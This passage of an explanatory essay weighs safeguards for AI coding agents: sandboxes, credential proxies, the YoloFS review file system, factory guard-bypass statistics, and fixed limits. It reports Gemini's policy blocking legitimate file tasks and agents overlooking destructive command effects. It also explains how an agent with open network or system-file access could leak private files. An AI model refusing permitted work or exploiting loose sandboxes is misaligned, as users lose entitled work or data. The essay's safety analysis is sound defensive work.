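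The 84% figure counts prompts, so it doesn't show how much harm the sandbox prevented. A sandbox probably helps most by limiting the damage when nobody is paying attention.

To protect users who have switched prompts off, a sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections. In the version Anthropic described, commands can change files only inside the project, and all internet traffic goes through a separate program that checks the destination. Both limits are needed because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any private file it can read, and an agent that can change system files could use them to gain network access.

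Limits on credentials can also protect users. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, the user's code-hosting credentials stay outside the sandbox. The agent sends each request to an intermediary program, which checks details such as the branch the request would change before adding the real credentials. An arrangement like this should stop an agent from deleting colleagues' branches, even if no one sees a prompt.

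Backups help only if they are complete and the agent can't reach them. Many programmers rely on Git, the most common version control system, for backups, but Git stores a project's history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. It also skips files the user has told it to ignore, which often include sensitive ones.

### Holding changes until the user accepts them

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes letting the agent work first and asking the user after the effects are visible. Its researchers built YoloFS, a file system (the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files) for Linux. The agent works as though its changes were real, but YoloFS keeps them separate from the user's files. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, moved or deleted, and accepts or discards the changes. The agent can't accept them itself.

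YoloFS also saves a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command changed. If a command did something unexpected, the agent can return to the previous snapshot and try another way.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a code formatter also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight without being told to look for it.

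In the remaining three tasks, the agent mistook the damage for part of the job. For example, one script copied a project's source code to another folder and then deleted the original. YoloFS had held back the changes, so the user's real files were intact, but a user who accepted the changes without looking would have lost the original folder. The researchers kept the projects to 10 to 41 lines of code to make the damage easier for the agent to notice. In a large project, both the agent and the user could miss more.

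On 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a single file, Claude Code interrupted the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and succeeded about equally often. Codex, with its sandbox, also averaged 0.4. These counts leave out the final review because it doesn't hold up the agent. If each of these small tasks ended with its own review, YoloFS would require 1.4 decisions per task, more than Claude Code alone. YoloFS saves effort only if users review many changes together.

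A long list of changes may be easier to judge than a long series of commands, because it shows what happened to the files. People could still accept the changes by reflex. A program answered the prompts in these tests, so the results don't show how carefully people would review them.

Undoing file changes can't take back a leaked password, so YoloFS prompts the user before a command reads files in sensitive places, and blocks the read if nobody answers in time. It manages only files, so it can't control changes to a remote database, sent messages or payments.

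### What factories learned from machine guards

For decades, some factory workers have bypassed the guards that keep their hands away from moving parts, because the guards can slow their work. Germany's statutory accident insurers surveyed 839 people, mostly workplace safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, respondents estimated that people bypassed safeguards on 27.2% of machines. They estimated that people did so temporarily, for certain tasks, on 17.2% of machines and permanently on 10%.

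These estimates came from volunteers rather than inspections, and they varied widely. An earlier German study, published in 2006, found that people had bypassed more than a third of all safeguards on metalworking machines. Both results suggest that bypassing is common even where someone could lose a hand as a result.

Workers bypass safeguards most often when the safeguards get in the way. When asked which tasks most often led to bypassing, 63.3% of respondents named finding and clearing faults, about half named setting up machines, and about half named repairs. These jobs often require a close view of moving parts. Of the respondents, 45.4% said that people often or permanently bypassed movable guards, such as doors that stop the machine when they open. Only 14.9% said so of devices such as light barriers, which detect a person without blocking the work.

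Managers' attitudes also seem to matter. Where managers tolerated bypassing, people bypassed safeguards on an estimated 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and accidents caused by bypassing were about twice as common. Tolerance may not have caused the difference, because small companies tolerated bypassing more often and may differ in other ways, such as having older machines.

The international standard for interlocked guards, ISO 14119, addresses people's motives for defeating guards as well as the guards themselves. ISO (2007), an amendment to the standard, called for interlocks that people can't defeat "in a reasonably foreseeable manner" and noted that alternative operating modes can remove the temptation. For instance, a machine might have a slow mode for repairs that lets a worker see the moving parts without disabling the protection. The 2013 edition went further by requiring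 designers to minimize the motivation to defeat interlocks, according to *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a guide from Fortress Safety, which sells them. DGUV also offers a matrix for assessing how strong the incentive is to bypass a machine's protection.

Agent makers could likewise find out which tasks lead users to turn on bypass mode and build a safer mode for those tasks. Auto mode and sandboxes already do some of this. If users mostly switch because test runs trigger too many prompts, a sandbox that can run the tests would help more than a sterner warning. The problem is harder than in factories because a worker who removes a guard can see the blade, while a programmer in bypass mode may not know which command is dangerous until it has run.

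### Whether some safeguards should have no off switch

A vendor could build a safeguard that users can't switch off. The main objection is that no vendor can foresee every legitimate task. In the YoloFS researchers' tests, Google's Gemini command-line agent completed only 55% of the tasks involving files outside the project, mostly because its built-in policy blocked access to them. Claude Code completed 97% without YoloFS, though the two agents used different models, which may explain part of the gap. Despite its strict policy, Gemini also interrupted users more often than any other agent tested.

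Anthropic ran into other problems with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that boundaries should be absolute and always on when typical users lack the expertise to judge exceptions. An office worker, for example, shouldn't have to interpret a shell command. Cowork therefore first ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and no part of the program could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working entirely. Anthropic later moved the part that converses with the user outside the virtual machine and kept the agent's code running inside. The isolation also prevented companies' security software from seeing what the agent did.

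People who can't remove a limit may also move to a less protective tool. Suppose an agent's safeguards prevent 60% of the harm its users would otherwise suffer, and a new fixed limit raises this to 65%. If a tenth of the users leave for a tool with no safeguards, and they account for a tenth of that harm, the overall reduction falls to 58.5%. The new limit increases total harm once those who leave account for more than about 8% of that harm. Nobody appears to have measured how many users a fixed limit drives away, but heavy users have the most to gain from leaving.

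Defenders of fixed limits can reply that a narrow one blocks legitimate actions so rarely that few people would leave over it. Suppose a limit blocks two legitimate actions a month, and the user spends five minutes doing each by hand, or ten minutes in total. If one user in 1,000 would otherwise lose 200 hours of work that month, the limit saves an average of 12 minutes per user, so it is just worth having. A broader limit that blocked 50 legitimate actions would take up more than four hours of each user's time and save far less than that, unless it also prevented many more accidents.

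This reply works better for boundaries than for prompts. A permanent prompt, such as the one Michael and Roesner found in ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, takes users' time and stops little if they approve it by reflex. A fixed rule that keeps the agent from accessing passwords works even when nobody is watching.

Even a narrow limit can hinder some users. Recent versions of Claude Code let users in bypass mode turn off the prompt that appears before deleting a home directory or drive. Anthropic recommends doing this only in an isolated environment that contains nothing they need to keep. Deleting everything may do no harm in a temporary container but could destroy years of photographs on a family computer. A vendor could therefore make the limit permanent on ordinary computers and let users remove it only inside a sandbox that the program recognizes. Claude Code already lets accounts with full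 control of the machine use bypass mode only inside a recognized sandbox.
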